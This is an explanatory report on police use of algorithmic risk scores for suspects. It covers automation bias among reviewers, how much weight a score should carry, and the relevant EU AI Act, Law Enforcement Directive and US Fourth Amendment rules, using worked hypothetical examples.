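*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested whether explanations help people who use a predictive policing system. Retired police officers and members of the public used the system with explanations in text, pictures or a combination of both. The combination increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations led people to trust the system to an appropriate degree.

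An explanation can still help if it gives the reviewer something to check. If the screen lists 22 points for a connection to a convicted thief, an officer can find out whether the two men know each other. Allegheny's tool showed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the values behind it might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

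Misleading performance figures can discourage reviewers from checking scores. One police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a system that predicted where car accidents would happen. Because accidents are rare, the system appeared to have "100% accuracy", which impressed senior managers, but only 20% of its warnings were right. He found that people understood the result when he described it as a one in five chance of an accident. An officer who hears only that a seller score is 99% accurate may see little reason to check a flag.

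De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on a machine, while having to answer to others reduced automation bias. Judges explain many of their decisions in public, where a defence lawyer can object, which may be one reason they override scores so often. A control room operator who rates a threat while a patrol car is on its way has little time and doesn't have to explain the rating in public.

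Experience with a tool could make people rely on it more, or less. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used very reliable systems, such as aviation, so officers might become less critical of a score that is usually right. In Virginia, however, the algorithm's influence on judges declined over the years. People also rely less on a machine after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, but officers will learn of those mistakes only if someone tells them how their cases ended.

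The organization also decides how free an officer is to disagree with the system. Selten and colleagues describe research in which Dutch police treated a predictive policing system as a "helping hand", while German officers using a similar one found it harder to depart from its recommendations. In Pasco County, deputies had to keep visiting a boy even though they could see he was staying out of trouble.

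Hardly any of this research involves investigators who review a risk score for a named suspect. A master's student at Brunel University designed an experiment to study such reviews, which was due to finish in September 2026. According to the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, participants with policing or intelligence experience read about a possible terrorism suspect's online searches, finances, contacts, travel and purchases, each with a plausible innocent explanation. Some also see a simulated risk score, a percentage for the model's accuracy and a suggested action.

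The experiment also tests whether participants feel less responsible for a decision when the AI seems to have settled the question. As of late August 2026, the project's entry contained no results. The plan was for about 24 people in each of five groups, enough to detect only large effects. If half of one group recommended action against the suspect, about 86% of another group would have to do so for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

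## Should a high score be one input, the deciding factor, or not used at all?

Because reviewers miss many wrong scores, an agency also needs a rule for how much a score may count. Most agencies call it one input among several. Some legal scholars would give it more weight because officers' judgement is often poor. Several civil liberties groups want police to stop scoring people altogether.

### What "one input" has to mean

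A high score can justify reading someone's listings without justifying a visit to his home. In the example of a million sellers, a flag helps an officer choose where to look, but most of the flagged people are innocent. If the score is only one input, officers use it to decide whom to look at, and they need separate facts about the person to justify any action.

*Predictive policing*, by the British rights group Liberty, calls for independent testing before use, a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision, and a ban only on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory.

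Agencies often promise never to act on a score alone, but this rules out very little. An officer could keep the promise by citing a score of 92 and the bicycle's low price, even though the price was already part of the score.

Under a stricter rule, the removal test, the officer sets the score aside and asks whether the remaining facts would justify the action. A stated-weight rule instead lets the score count, but only by an amount that tests have established. Rich comes closer to the stated-weight rule in *Machine learning, automated suspicion algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, where he argues that if an algorithm's output cannot justify suspicion by itself, it should be considered together with all the other circumstances.

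The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose police may search a home only if guilt is more likely than not. Daniel Reed is one of the 1,000 sellers whose listings match a reported theft, and 20% of those sellers are guilty. A witness saw the thief drive off in a white van, and Reed owns one. If guilty sellers are three times as likely as honest ones to own a white van, Reed's odds of guilt rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a chance of 43%. That is too low to allow a search under the removal test.

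The system also flagged Reed. In the more realistic version of that example, it flagged 90% of guilty sellers and 10% of honest ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the van and the flag are independent, the odds become 27:4, a probability of 87%, and the stated-weight rule permits the search.

The removal test can also be the harsher rule. Suppose the other evidence put the chance of Reed's guilt at 60%, but the system had not flagged him. Only 10% of guilty sellers in the pool go unflagged, compared with 90% of honest ones, so the missing flag would reduce the chance to about 14%. An officer who ignored the system would still search his home. A police force could avoid this by counting a low score in a person's favour but not counting a high one against them.

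These calculations depend on error rates that someone would have to measure on real suspects. Without a measurement, nobody can say how much weight the flag deserves, so it should count for nothing and the two rules give the same result. As far as public documents show, nobody has measured these error rates for scores based on posts and listings.

The removal test is hard to apply honestly, because an officer who has seen a score of 92 may find the white van more suspicious than it is. A colleague who does not know the score could judge the remaining facts instead. Those facts would have to provide real corroboration, which the line-ups in the face recognition cases did not.

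### The case for more weight

People who make decisions without software also generalize from past cases. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) compares a hypothetical bail algorithm that uses a defendant's age, sex and alleged crime with a judge who also considers demeanour, criminal record, employment and drug use. Both rely on patterns among other people, but researchers have tested the algorithm's patterns, whereas the judge's come from personal experience and professional opinion.

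Simmons (2016) applies a similar argument to the police. He expects predictive algorithms to provide far more accurate assessments of whether officers have enough grounds for a stop, search or arrest, so that they stop and search fewer innocent people. He also sees obstacles, including the use of improper factors such as race in the data and the American legal requirement that suspicion be specific to the individual. *Combatting Police Discrimination* proposes calculating how likely a search of a particular pedestrian is to turn up contraband or other evidence. Officers could then make fewer fruitless searches, and the burden on racial minorities might shrink.

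The American studies of judges support part of this case, since some overrides seem to have added bias or error. But other judges improved on the algorithm, and seeing a score did not make judges' decisions more accurate in the field experiment. Supporters of giving scores more weight could reply that judges cannot benefit from a score they often override.

Criminal justice has long used prediction, but even well-known tools make many mistakes. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, describes a 1933 model from Chicago that sorted prisoners into nine groups and gave parole boards the rearrest rate for past members of each group. A modern successor is COMPAS, which ProPublica tested in 2016. Of the people COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend, police arrested 61% for some crime within two years, according to *AI in Law Enforcement*, a page by the American privacy group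 EPIC. The tool was also more likely to misclassify Black defendants than white defendants as high risk.

Reporters could test COMPAS's predictions of rearrest against arrest records. Nobody can look up which of a million online sellers are thieves, because many thefts remain unsolved. A thief can also change his prices overnight to lower his score, while a prisoner's age at first arrest is fixed. Success in predicting rearrest is therefore weak evidence that a score based on posts and listings would outperform a detective.

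A fair test would have a detective and the software assess the same few hundred old listings, all from sellers whom investigators later cleared or confirmed as thieves. If the software did better, its score would deserve more weight in similar cases. So far, the argument justifies running the test but not deferring to the score.

Police could also use statistics without scoring sellers. *Combatting Police Discrimination* recommends treating stops as programmes rather than isolated events. A force could calculate how often each squad's searches find anything, and whether searches of one group find nothing more often than searches of another. It could then use the results to help correct officers' habits, the problem that supporters of algorithms want to solve.

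### The case against scoring people

Like the research groups in all four countries they studied, Ferris and Lyall conclude that police must not use such systems. Where there is no ban yet, they ask for rigorous testing, public transparency and a way for people to get redress.

Opponents of using the scores argue mainly that they lead to discrimination. They cite France's human rights ombudsman, who found that police were 20 times as likely to stop young men perceived as Black or Arab as the rest of the population. A Belgian officer told Amnesty International, "We've got to discriminate, because otherwise, we wouldn't catch anyone." Software trained on that officer's arrests would repeat his choices, which EPIC calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

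The officer was discriminating without a score, though, so a ban on scoring would not stop him. Ferris and Lyall's stronger point is that people often don't know a system has singled them out, so they cannot challenge it. Someone an officer stops in the street at least knows about the stop and can ask why.

They also argue that these systems can violate the presumption of innocence. Jorgensen discusses a broad sense of that presumption, under which police should treat people as law-abiding until their own conduct gives reason to do otherwise. A score that rises because of what other people have done conflicts with this principle before any trial. Reading a public listing does not violate the presumption in its narrow sense, which concerns trials.

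Jorgensen would allow police to use a predictor only if people can control it and can know that it counts against them. Any extra burden that people cannot avoid must bring those same people benefits that outweigh it. Reed can control his prices, but not whether a former teammate commits theft. He can avoid having a new account only by never selling anything online. Jorgensen suspects that few uses in criminal justice would meet her conditions, though she thinks some tools against white-collar crime might.

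Police could object that thieves would evade any predictor they knew about. Jorgensen answers that this matters less when the predictor is closely connected with the crime. Would-be bombers who know that buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertilizer attracts attention can avoid buying it, but that makes an attack harder. A low price has no such connection with theft, because a thief can charge more and still sell stolen bicycles.

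Another objection to monitoring posts is that much of what the software counts is lawful speech. In Fresno, even posts about a card game raised a woman's risk index. People who hear of such cases may keep quiet about the police or a protest, which lawyers call a chilling effect. If the police keep the list of risky words secret, people have to guess and may avoid more than they need to, but publishing it shows them which lawful opinions to keep to themselves. Jorgensen's demand for transparency therefore works better for prices than for political speech.

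The size of this effect is hard to measure because unwritten posts leave no record. Researchers would have to compare what people write before and after they learn about the monitoring. The effect would be larger for a well-known system than for a secret one, so a lack of public concern would not show that a system is harmless.

Police leaders reply that data help them prevent crimes. Colonel Patrick Perrot, who coordinates AI for the French gendarmerie, calls anticipation a "determining factor", and Fresno's police chief said that more information made everyone safer. If they are right, a ban would also harm people, because police would prevent fewer crimes. Police failed to notice Dylann Roof's online threats, which shows how much harm can follow a missed warning.

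A ban on scores would still allow police to act on a threat that someone reports or an officer reads. They would lose only the warnings that nobody would have noticed without the score. In Chicago, the first version of the list included three of the 405 people killed in the following year, so protecting everyone on it could have saved at most three of them. A ban would be much harder to defend if a system found many more victims in time to protect them.

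### Group statistics and evidence about one person

Even if a score were accurate and unbiased, it might be wrong to punish a person because of a statistic. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a cab weaving across the road at night causes Mrs Smith to crash. She could not see its colour, but the Red Cab company operated six out of ten cabs in town that night, so there is a 60% chance that Red Cab was responsible. A civil court requires only that the company's responsibility be more probable than not, yet most people feel uncomfortable about making it pay. Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance.

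People would feel more comfortable if a witness said the cab looked red, even though witnesses make mistakes. Thomson explains this by arguing that individualized evidence is causally connected to the fact in question. If the cab was red, that explains why it looked red to the witness. The number of red cabs in town has no such connection with the accident, so a jury that relied on that number alone could reach the right verdict only by luck.

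Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a stadium with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom bought tickets. John, one of the spectators, is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but it seems wrong to convict him on that basis. Their explanation is that the court's belief in his guilt would not be sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the court would most probably not have held it had it been false. If John had been one of the ten people with tickets, the statistic would have been the same, and the court would still have convicted him. A video of him climbing the fence is different, because it would probably not exist if he had bought a ticket.

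Enoch and colleagues argue that courts should not value sensitivity for its own sake, because a more accurate court is better for defendants than one with philosophically superior beliefs. They object to the statistic on practical grounds, because the law gives John no incentive to buy a ticket if the court will convict him whatever he does. The home visits in Pasco County had a similar flaw, because good behaviour did not end them.

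A risk score can combine both kinds of evidence. Reed's low prices are individualized evidence in Thomson's sense, although very weak, because his being a thief could explain them. But he would get the 22 points for knowing a convicted thief even if he had never stolen anything. Without those points, his score drops from 72 to 50 and no longer produces a flag.

Sensitivity alone does not make a flag reliable. In the example of a million sellers, the system is unlikely to flag any given honest seller, but most of its flags are still wrong.

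Chiao doubts that courts distinguish as sharply between statistics and individual evidence as these examples suggest. Courts accept DNA evidence even when a database search first produced the suspect, although its strength depends on how rare the DNA profile is. Enoch and colleagues respond that DNA evidence is sensitive, because police would probably not have found an innocent man's DNA at the scene. Chiao also points out that demanding individual evidence can hurt defendants. In 1987, the US Supreme Court rejected Warren McCleskey's challenge to his death sentence because his statistics on racial bias did not show that anyone had discriminated against him personally.

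Chiao would judge a method by its errors across many cases, not by what would have happened in a single case. That standard cannot support using an untested score, because nobody knows what errors the score produces.

These arguments mostly concern verdicts, and they have less force against a decision to investigate. Thomson thinks people need more assurance when a mistake would do more harm. For example, it is fine to say from memory that there is chicken in the icebox if being wrong means a wasted trip to the kitchen, but not if being wrong would be disastrous. Enoch and colleagues accept that relying on statistics may not be objectionable at all in some decisions about allocating resources or taking precautions. Choosing which public listings to read first is close to such a decision, but searching a home is not.

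The number of innocent people affected also matters. Bambauer argues in *Hassle* that the real benefit of requiring individual suspicion is to limit "hassle", the chance that an innocent person will experience a search or seizure. Suppose one method leads police to search 20 homes in a town and another leads them to search 2,000, and half of each method's searches find stolen goods. The methods are equally precise, but the second disturbs 1,000 innocent households instead of ten. Police should therefore count visits and searches as well as measure precision.

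### What each position permits

| Decision | One input | More weight | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look further | A score alone may prompt an officer to read public material | A tested score sets the order of cases, and officers need a reason to depart from it | Police start from a complaint, a theft report or another specific fact |
| Approach | Separate facts must justify the visit or stop, though a tested score may tip the balance under the stated-weight rule | A score may be enough if tests show that it is right often enough | Only facts that police obtained without scoring people count |
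| Search | The same rule applies, with stronger separate facts | Tests must show a higher precision than for an approach | As for an approach, with stronger facts |
| Arrest | Separate evidence must connect the person with an offence | Tests must show a very high precision for the offence in question | Police need evidence of an offence that owes nothing to a score |

The entries describe what each position would allow in principle, though the law may forbid some of it. The position that gives the score more weight depends on the score's precision, which is unknown if the score hasn't been tested. An untested score therefore cannot justify an approach, a search or an arrest under that position either.

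The remaining disagreement is over whether a high score should lead police to look further at someone. The case for a ban is strongest when software collects everyone's posts, because the collection can discourage lawful speech even if no officer reads the results. It is weaker when police look for particular stolen goods. For example, a detective who searches a marketplace for a stolen bicycle's frame number is investigating a known theft and isn't scoring anyone.

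## What does European Union law require before police act on a score?

European Union law partly determines whether police may look further into someone because of a score. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some predictions of crime, so police may not make them even to decide whose listings to read. An older law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police use of personal data and limits decisions made by software alone, whether or not the software counts as AI.

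### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans selling or using an AI system that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, or putting one into service for that purpose. The ban applies only if the assessment or prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as behaviour.

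The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The main guide to this wording is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

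"Solely" describes what the assessment rests on, not who makes the final decision, so a police force cannot avoid the ban just by having an officer approve each score. If the officer sees only the profile, the assessment still rests solely on profiling. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the exception more loosely, suggesting that the ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment, which will normally rest on objective facts. The European Commission instead requires both a human assessment and facts that already support it, as does Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*.

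A force could also try to get around the word "solely" by adding other information to the profile. To prevent this, the European Commission expects any added element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", though it does not say how much is enough. Adding the number of recent bicycle thefts in the region to Daniel Reed's score would hardly qualify, because that number is the same for every seller.

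### A sweep of posts and listings

Suppose a police force uses a system that reads every post and listing in a region and scores a million sellers on their risk of selling stolen goods. The system has learned from past cases how to weigh prices, account ages, contacts and phrases. Before the software runs, nobody has any fact linking Reed, one of the sellers, to a crime. All three conditions appear to hold, and the exception does not apply.

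The closest example in the guidelines is a tax authority that runs every taxpayer's return through a predictive tool to find possible criminal offences. The tool uses traits such as dual nationality and number of children, and opaque variables it has inferred. The European Commission considers this normally prohibited because the authority has neither objective facts about a particular person nor reasonable suspicion, the legal minimum of specific facts that police need before a stop. It also considers a tool likely to be illegal if it rates children as riskier because a sibling or friend has a high rating. Reed likewise received 22 points for knowing a convicted thief.

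If an officer follows up the flag and finds that Reed's bicycle has the frame number of a stolen one, the police have good evidence against him. This discovery would not make the sweep lawful, because the Act bans using the system to make the assessment and requires the facts to exist beforehand. Whether a court could still use the evidence would depend largely on national law.

### Ranking sellers after a reported theft

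In a second invented system, a victim reports a stolen bicycle, and the software takes the 1,000 sellers whose listings match it and ranks them by how likely they are to be involved. The police now have an objective fact linked to a crime, but nothing in the report connects Reed to the theft. The European Commission mainly has in mind cases where police already reasonably suspect the person, and they have no such suspicion about most of the 1,000 sellers.

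The police would be at less legal risk if a detective first picked out sellers for other reasons, such as a white van like the one a witness saw, and then used the software to help assess them. In one of the Commission's examples of permitted use, police already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of their own part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. An AI system then combines place-based crime forecasts with records of where the suspects' vehicles have been.

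The software could instead rank the listings by how closely they resemble the stolen bicycle. That would not assess the risk that any seller is a criminal, so the ban probably would not apply. The detective would still have to find out which seller, if any, was involved.

A police force would take a considerable legal risk if it argued that the ban does not cover the ranking of sellers because the ranking concerns a past crime. The argument rests on the European Commission's description of the banned assessments as forward-looking in principle. They concern offences that people have not yet committed, or may be committing or preparing now, while the ranking estimates who was involved in last week's theft. But the tax example weakens this argument, because a false statement in a return already filed also lies in the past. A seller who still has a stolen bicycle on offer may also be committing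 an offence at that moment.

### Is a suspicious listing an objective fact?

Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts", as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A listing arguably counts as one, because anyone can check its price and it records something Reed did, unlike his nationality or place of birth. The European Commission also permits software that categorizes actual behaviour, such as dangerous behaviour in a crowd, if a person meaningfully assesses the result. In that example, the software itself seems to supply the first sign of a crime.

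However, the fact must also link directly to a criminal activity, and a low price does so only by inference from what other sellers have done. In the tax example, the Commission describes inferred, predictive information as non-objective and hard to verify. The more convincing reading is that a listing that identifies a stolen item is enough, but an ordinary cheap listing is not. The table applies this reading to what the police might know about Reed before they use the software.

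| What the police know | Enough for the exception? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| His price is well below the usual one | Probably not | Only a comparison with other sellers makes it suspicious |
| He knows a convicted thief | Probably not | The crime was someone else's |
| He listed the same model in the same town a day after the theft | Unclear | The timing points to a particular theft, but honest sellers can fit it too |
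| A photograph shows the frame number of the stolen bicycle | Probably | Anyone can check the number, and it identifies the item |
| He told a buyer in a public post that the bicycle was stolen | Probably | His own words concern a specific crime, though he may have been joking |

Once the police have such facts, the exception does not limit which variables the software may use. The European Commission would let a judge deciding on pre-trial detention consult a tool trained on age group, social behaviour, income and employment status, because the decision rests on other legal grounds. By the same reasoning, a detective who had matched the frame number could consult a score based in part on Reed's friendships. Opponents of scoring people would object that the match does not make his friendships fairer evidence. The AI Act largely leaves that objection to other laws, such as those on discrimination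 and data protection.

### What falls outside the ban

The Act does not treat software as AI if it only applies rules that people have written. If police staff chose by hand the points that make up Reed's score of 72, the ban might not cover the system, but it would cover one that learned nearly identical points from past cases. This gap could matter because most of the European systems that Ferris and Lyall surveyed use classic statistics rather than AI.

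The ban does not cover scores given to companies, but the European Commission warns that when someone trades under their own name, scoring the business may amount to scoring the person. The ban also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor tax irregularities, even if the investigation turns up signs of a crime. Authorities cannot avoid the ban by calling an offence administrative, because the Court of Justice applies its own definition of a criminal offence.

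A marketplace may score its sellers for fraud to protect its own business. But if police ask it to predict which sellers are criminals, it acts on their behalf, and the ban can apply to it too. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum criticizes the guidelines for not explaining where national security ends and police work begins, but notes that a product sold for both purposes must comply with the Act.

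### When a score becomes social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans social scoring. The ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

Considering additional facts protects police less here than under the ban on crime prediction. The European Commission says it is enough for the score to play a sufficiently important role in the decision to treat someone worse, even if a person has also weighed other facts. The treatment need not cause any particular harm, and the Commission gives the example of singling people out for extra inspections.

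Reading one of Reed's listings once would not count as an evaluation over a period of time, but following his account for months might. It also matters how closely the police's use of the data relates to the context it came from. Using bicycle listings to investigate bicycle theft is close to the purpose for which sellers posted them. Posts about a card game, like those that raised a woman's index in Fresno, have no apparent connection with how dangerous someone is. The Commission's examples of banned practices include a welfare agency estimating benefit fraud partly from people's behaviour on social platforms.

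Buyers' star ratings of a seller are not social scoring in themselves, because they only add up individual opinions. They can become part of social scoring if an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the seller.

Police still have considerable latitude to score people. According to the European Commission, this ban does not cover police scoring, even when the data come from several contexts, if the data are relevant to a specific police purpose and the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate under criminal and police law. The provider and the police force must show this if a supervisory authority checks the system. A European force that copied Pasco County might be able to show that arrest records were relevant, but it would find it much harder to justify repeated visits to a boy who was staying out of trouble.

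### Oversight of permitted systems

The Act classifies police systems that fall under the exception for human assessments as high-risk. Article 14 then requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, while remaining aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's web page *Article 14*, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions based on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require a second reviewer for a risk score based on posts or listings.

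Article 26 requires a police force using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For crime predictions, the European Commission adds that these people should ensure that any assessment rests on objective facts linked to a crime. They should also intervene to prevent harm, and stop using the system if it does not work as intended. A deputy who had to keep visiting people because their names were on a list would not have the authority that Article 26 requires.

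Checking whether reviewers have attended a course is much easier than checking whether they catch wrong scores. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer understands a system's limits well enough. A force could give its reviewers flags already known to be right or wrong and count how many of each they reject. These articles do not set a pass mark for such a test.

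A system that the law permits can still work badly. In a footnote, the European Commission cites OxRec, a Dutch probation service tool for predicting reoffending, as an example of the opportunities crime prediction offers. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation later found OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The probation service had used the tool about 44,000 times a year, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. Having an officer review each score would not have replaced the outdated data.

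The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the start to depend on its own decision that the standards were available. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on a fixed date.

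The European Union's regulation gives more time to systems already on the market when the delayed duties start to apply. Providers and public authorities must bring these systems into line by 2 August 2030. Other copies of the same model get the same extra time as long as the design does not change significantly, so a police force could buy an old model in 2029 without the new duties applying at once. The bans in Article 5(1)(c) and (d) already apply, and neither the delay nor the extra time affects them.

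The same regulation weakened the general duty to train staff, which now requires only measures to support their understanding of AI. But it also now lets police forces that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A force could then compare false positives between ethnic groups, which Avon and Somerset's comparison of average scores did not do. The regulation does not require forces to make this comparison.

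### Decisions by machine alone

The 2016 Law Enforcement Directive applies whether or not the software counts as AI. Under Article 11, police may not make a decision based solely on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. National or EU law can authorize such decisions, but its safeguards must include the right to have a human intervene. Such decisions may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, only with suitable protection. Profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data is illegal even if an officer reviews every result.

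In Article 11, "solely" concerns how police reach the decision, so it has a different role than in the AI Act's ban on crime prediction. Article 11 would clearly apply if software automatically put Reed's name on a list of people to arrest. If the software only moved his listing to the top of an officer's reading list, the effect on him would probably be too small for Article 11 to apply. A watch list that leads to repeated questioning falls between these two cases.

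The harder problem arises when an officer formally decides but in practice follows the score. The Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and lenders used the scores to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could not have explained the score and SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, so neither company would have been fully accountable.

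The same reasoning could apply when a vendor supplies a crime score and officers nearly always act on it. But a high acceptance rate, like the one for Spain's VioGén, would not by itself prove that officers drew strongly on the score. The SCHUFA judgment also interprets the EU's general data protection law, not the Law Enforcement Directive. The relevant provisions of the two laws are worded similarly, so a court could well extend the reasoning to the police, but the judgment does not do so.

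### What the review of a flag must include

The court described human review in more detail in a 2022 judgment on air passenger data, in a case brought by the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains. Airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which automatically compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. A member of staff must review every match before the unit passes it on. The court noted that reviewers had found the match to be wrong for at least five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019.

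Reviewers therefore upheld at most one flag in six. That figure depends on their judgement, and it does not show how many of the passengers they referred were really involved in crime or how many criminals the system missed.

The court allowed the screening to continue only under strict conditions. Member states must give reviewers clear, precise rules with objective criteria, so that different officers judge the same match by the same standards. Reviewers must establish whether the match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether it is free of discrimination. Staff must document what they did. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's.

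The screening criteria must also cover circumstances in a person's favour as well as those against them. Reed's score reflected only circumstances against him. It rose because his account was new, but it would not have fallen if he had posted a receipt for the bicycle.

The court did not allow self-learning systems that change the criteria without human involvement. It was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would prevent the passenger from challenging the flag effectively. People need to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, even if they cannot see the criteria right away. A judge must be able to examine the criteria.

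These rules apply directly only to air passenger data. The European Commission thinks the judgment may be relevant to what "human assessment" means in the AI Act. If courts agree, an officer who glances at a score of 92 and clicks "confirm" will not have carried out a human assessment.

### France's collection of posts and listings

France's finance law for 2020 set up a trial, initially for three years, that let tax and customs authorities automatically collect and analyse what people posted publicly on online platforms, including social networks and marketplaces. The authorities were looking for undeclared businesses, false claims of living abroad for tax purposes and trade in illegal goods. For example, they might suspect an undeclared business if someone who claimed to sell bicycles only occasionally listed 40 a month.

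The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, largely upheld the trial in its decision 2019-796 DC of December 2019. It recognized that the data collection interfered with privacy and could discourage people from expressing themselves online. It accepted the trial because the authorities could not use face recognition and could use only what people had deliberately made public about themselves, which excluded anything that required a password or registration.

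The council also relied on a safeguard that applied after the software found something. The authorities could not open criminal, tax or customs proceedings without individually assessing the person's situation, and they could not base that assessment exclusively on the automated results. An official would have to find out, for example, whether the 40 bicycles belonged to a charity the seller volunteers for.

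The council struck down one part of the law, which would have let the authorities search the posts of people who had failed to file a tax return after a formal reminder. It found this disproportionate because the authorities already knew about the missing return and did not need mass collection to discover it.

The French safeguard applies later than the AI Act's. It requires an individual assessment before proceedings begin, but not before the software collects and analyses everyone's public posts. Under Article 5(1)(d), a system that predicts criminal offences solely from those posts is already illegal at the analysis stage. That ban does not cover administrative tax offences, so the software may have examined a great many honest sellers before any individual assessment takes place.

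## What may police in the United States and Britain do on the strength of a score?

In the United States and Britain, the main limits on police use of a score come from older rules on how much suspicion an officer needs before stopping, searching or arresting someone. The European Union's AI Act does not govern police work in either country. American courts developed their rules on suspicion for witnesses, informants and anonymous callers, so a judge deciding how much suspicion Daniel Reed's score of 72 justifies would probably start with the cases on tips.

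### Two levels of suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, while an arrest or a full search usually requires probable cause. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the Supreme Court described probable cause as "a fair probability that contraband or evidence of a crime will be found". Reasonable suspicion can rest on fewer or less reliable facts, but it must be more than a hunch.

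Judges consider everything the officer knew at the time and how reliable that information was. If one source is weak, the officer needs more facts from other sources. A score doesn't have to prove anything by itself, but an officer who relies on it must be able to explain why it is credible.

### What corroboration adds to a tip

In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson treats a crime forecast as a data-driven "tip". The comparison is useful because an officer who receives a flag, like one who receives an anonymous call, has an accusation and little idea of what it is based on.

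In April 1987, an anonymous caller told police in Montgomery, Alabama, that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment building at a certain time. The caller said she would drive a brown station wagon with a broken taillight to Dobey's Motel, carrying about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers found the car, watched a woman get into it, followed her for four miles along the most direct route to the motel, and stopped her just before she reached it. She let them search the car, and they found marijuana in the attaché case. They later found three milligrams of cocaine, about a ten-thousandth of an ounce, in her purse.

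The U.S. Supreme Court held that the call alone would not have justified the stop, because nothing about it showed that the caller was honest or well informed. The officers' observations supported the call enough to justify the stop, though the court called it a close case. Anyone could have described the woman's parked car, but few people would have known where she was about to drive, so a caller who predicted the trip probably knew her well and might also know about the drugs.

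Justice Stevens disagreed, arguing that neighbours often know a commuter's routine without knowing what is in her bag, and that White might have worked at the motel. He added that the caller could have been another police officer with a hunch. Software trained on arrests creates a similar problem, because a flag may repeat earlier officers' suspicions while appearing to come from an independent source.

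The court set a limit ten years later. An anonymous caller in Miami said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young men there, one in a plaid shirt. They searched him and found a gun, but the court ruled unanimously that the search was illegal. Justice Ginsburg (2000), in *Florida v. J.L.*, explained that an accurate description only helps police find the person the caller means. A tip must also be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", and finding the gun could not justify the search afterwards.

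Much of what an officer can easily confirm about Reed helps identify him without supporting the accusation, as the plaid shirt did. The officer can establish that the account is his, that he lives at the listed address and that he is selling four bicycles. These checks reduce the risk of visiting the wrong man, but they would turn out the same way if he were honest. A frame number that matches a theft report does support the accusation. If officers search Reed's garage on the score alone and find a stolen bicycle, the discovery does not make the search legal.

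*Navarette v. California* (2014) shows that police can sometimes stop a vehicle on a tip with little corroboration. A woman called 911, reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off the road, and gave its licence plate. About 18 minutes later, a highway patrol officer found the truck 19 miles further south. He followed it for five minutes, saw nothing wrong with the driving and stopped it anyway. Officers then smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it.

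In *Prado Navarette v. California*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a traffic stop based on a 911 call, finding it a reasonable response to possible drunk driving. Justice Thomas gave three reasons to believe the caller. She claimed to have experienced the event herself, she reported it soon afterwards, and 911 calls can be traced, which discourages false reports. He added that police can have reasonable suspicion without ruling out innocent explanations.

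Justice Scalia (2014), dissenting in *Lorenzo Prado Navarette and Jose Prado Navarette, Petitioners v. California*, answered that anyone who saw the truck could have said where it was. He also thought the five minutes of faultless driving counted against the accusation, since a drunk driver would probably have swerved again. Thomas replied that drivers take more care when they notice a police car.

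### Is a score better or worse than a caller?

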